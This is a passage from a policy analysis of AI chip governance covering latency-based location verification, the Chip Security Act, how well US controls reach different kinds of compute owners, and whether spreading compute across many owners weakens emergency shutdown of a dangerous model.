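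A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, because it holds a secret key, and times the reply. Signals cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, and the message has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. A chip smuggled to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer without extracting the key.

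Real networks add delays, so the result is approximate. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said the method would locate a chip to roughly the right country. This is enough to detect a chip moved from Malaysia to China, but not one moved to another building in Malaysia.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification for exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: inspections, statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), any one of these may be enough, and the Commerce Department would choose. Rehman, who is not a lawyer but quotes the bill at length, worries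 that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones. An owner that knew the date could move chips in or out before the inspectors came.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. Lawmakers had been trying since July to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes this effort as an escalation of the technology rivalry with China. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

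The version of the bill that a House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. If the bill became law at the end of 2026 and officials used the full year, the requirement would start at the end of 2027. If the number of chips abroad also grew as fast as the world total, about 40% of the compute abroad at the end of 2028 would have arrived before the requirement started. The bill covers those older chips only when someone moves or transfers them. It also doesn't apply to chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is.

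The chip industry opposes the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", and Nvidia has called hardware tracking and shutdown features a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". *The Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026), a law journal note, also criticizes the bill but grants that it may be well intended.

The supporters have the better evidence on feasibility. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that working prototypes already run on H100s and that chips already send out data on temperature and power use. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that two sources told Reuters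 that Google's parent company already uses something similar to track its TPUs.

Nvidia's security objection is stronger against remote shutdown than against location checks. An attacker who took over a shutdown feature could disable thousands of data centers, while one who took over a location check would mostly learn where chips are. The office of Senator Tom Cotton, a sponsor of the checks, conceded in a March 2026 letter that "no tool is foolproof".

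### Controls by kind of owner

The table shows how well the American government, or companies under American law, could use each control on each group's chips. "Strong" means the control would work on most of the group's chips, "partial" on some, and "weak" on few or none. The last row assumes that the Chip Security Act passes.

| Control | Hyperscaler | American neocloud | Foreign neocloud | Lab | State program | Gulf site | Chinese company |
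|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing new chips | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Export license | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak | Weak | Strong | Partial |
| Customer checks | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| Suspending an account | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| Emergency order | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong | Weak | Partial | Weak |
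| Cutting power | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Location check | New chips abroad | New chips abroad | New chips abroad | New chips abroad | New chips | New chips | Diverted chips |

Washington can easily give orders to hyperscalers, but they are hard for anyone else to control. Google, for example, designs its own chips, owns many of its data centers and uses much of the compute itself. If Nvidia refused to supply it, Google would still have TPUs, and no cloud company could suspend Google's use of its own chips. Export licenses rarely affect hyperscalers because most of their chips are in the United States and recent rules exempt them in several other countries.

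OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to more controls because they rent most of their chips. The companies they rent from could suspend their access, and the June 2026 order showed how quickly a lab may comply with the government. Their position will change somewhat as they acquire their own hardware. Google DeepMind is subject to the same controls as its parent company.

The grades for foreign neoclouds depend on their customers. Washington could give orders to Microsoft at Narvik, but at Glomfjord it would have to rely on the November rule and Nscale's need for more Nvidia chips.

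State programs get mostly weak grades because the table is written from an American point of view. EuroHPC could quickly stop a project on its supercomputers, and European governments could also cut the power. Washington could do little except stop the next delivery of chips.

Export licenses are the strongest control at Gulf sites. Some Emirati companies no longer need one, but their exemption is temporary. Controls over installed chips are stronger where Microsoft or Oracle runs the site than where Humain does.

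Some controls get partial grades for Chinese companies because these companies buy chips from Nvidia and AMD and rent others abroad. American companies can't suspend a customer that runs its own chips in China, and Huawei can replace some of the hardware they refuse to sell. The Chinese government could use most of these controls itself.

### Do more owners mean less control?

More owners mean more people to persuade in an emergency. Suppose a government orders every owner to stop a dangerous model, and each independently has a 5% chance of failing to comply in time. The table compares five equal owners with fifty.

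| | 5 owners | 50 owners |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that stays on if one owner fails | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that at least one fails | 23% | 92% |
| Average share of compute that stays on | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that 20% or more stays on | 23% | Under 0.1% |

With fifty owners, some compute almost certainly stays on, but a large share almost never does. Having more owners is therefore worse if the model needs only a few thousand chips to keep running, and better if it becomes dangerous only with a large part of the world's compute. The average share that stays on is the same in both cases.

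That result assumes that small owners are as reliable as large ones, which is doubtful. In 2025, SemiAnalysis began rating companies that rent out GPUs. It put CoreWeave in the top tier but found that some companies in the bottom tier lacked basic security certifications. A company without certification may have no tested procedure for an emergency, though having it doesn't prove that a company is secure. The roughly 50,000 GPUs missing from Megaspeed's sites are a more serious example. If small owners had a 15% chance of failing instead of 5%, the average share that stayed on would also triple.

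Owners' failures also aren't independent. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a serious flaw in Nvidia software that many cloud companies use to run customers' programs on GPUs. The flaw could have let one customer reach other customers' data on the same machine. Fifty owners that run the same flawed software could fail together, so having more owners protects less against a large failure than it appears from the table.

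Involving more countries causes a different kind of delay. A US government order binds CoreWeave and Microsoft directly, but a request to Nscale might have to go through British or Norwegian authorities, who would want to see evidence and might disagree. The Nayara case suggests that the customer may sue in yet another country.

New owners may not reduce control by much. Many of them rent to the same tenants. At the end of 2025, Microsoft owned about 3.5 million H100e and rented roughly 520,000 more from CoreWeave, so one order to Microsoft could have affected about 4 million, or a fifth of the world total. American companies also run much of the capacity abroad, and nearly every new owner outside China depends on Nvidia, TSMC and the same three memory makers for its next chips.

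These shared dependencies work at different speeds. Shared tenants and American operators help in the first hours of an emergency, if the tenant cooperates. Shared suppliers help over months, by withholding new chips from an uncooperative owner. The claim that more owners mean less control is therefore most accurate when a government has to act within hours and the chips serve many small customers or a tenant not subject to American law. It is least accurate when a neocloud rents its chips to Microsoft or Meta.

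Concentration also means that a single breach could expose more compute. An intruder who gained full control of Google's systems at the end of 2025 would have had access to about 5 million H100e, six times as much as at CoreWeave. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) describes American data centers as attractive targets because they hold concentrated data and restricted chips, and run on control systems that an attacker could manipulate. It also cites warnings from American agencies that state-sponsored hackers are gaining footholds in critical infrastructure to prepare for later attacks. Google can afford far better security than a small cloud company, but attackers also have more reason to spend years trying to break into its systems.

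An uncooperative owner would be harder to deal with than a hacked one. If a company with a quarter of the world's compute refused an order, a government could withhold new chips, but the company would keep the millions it already had while it fought the order in court. Shutting off its power might also disrupt the hospitals, banks and government offices that use its cloud. Shutting down a neocloud with 1% of the world's chips would cause much less disruption.

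### When the uncontrolled share stays the same

Even a small percentage of the world's compute can be a large amount. If no effective control reached 5% of the 20 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025, 1 million H100e would be uncontrolled, close to the 1.19 million that Anthropic was using at the time. If the world's stock tripled and the percentage stayed the same, the uncontrolled amount would grow to 3 million, slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic together were using at the end of 2025.

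| World total (million H100e) | 5% beyond reach (million H100e) | Share that would keep it at 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 5.0% |
| 44 (July 2026) | 2.2 | 2.3% |
| 60 | 3.0 | 1.7% |

The amount of uncontrolled compute can grow even while its share falls. From Washington's point of view, the chips inside China are an example. Their share of the world total fell from about 10% at the end of 2025 to an estimated 5.5% to 8.5% a year later, but their capacity grew from about 2 million H100e to between 3.2 million and 4.5 million. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover far more of the world's compute than either government could control alone.

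If the danger is a race between countries or companies, an owner's share of the world's compute is more informative than the amount, because rivals' compute is growing too. If the danger is a model that is already dangerous, the amount matters more, because running the model takes the same number of chips however many the rest of the world buys.

How the uncontrolled chips are distributed also matters. A million H100s on one campus, running for 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly 150 times the usual estimate for training GPT-4. The same chips scattered among a thousand owners couldn't easily do that, but they could still run many copies of a trained model.
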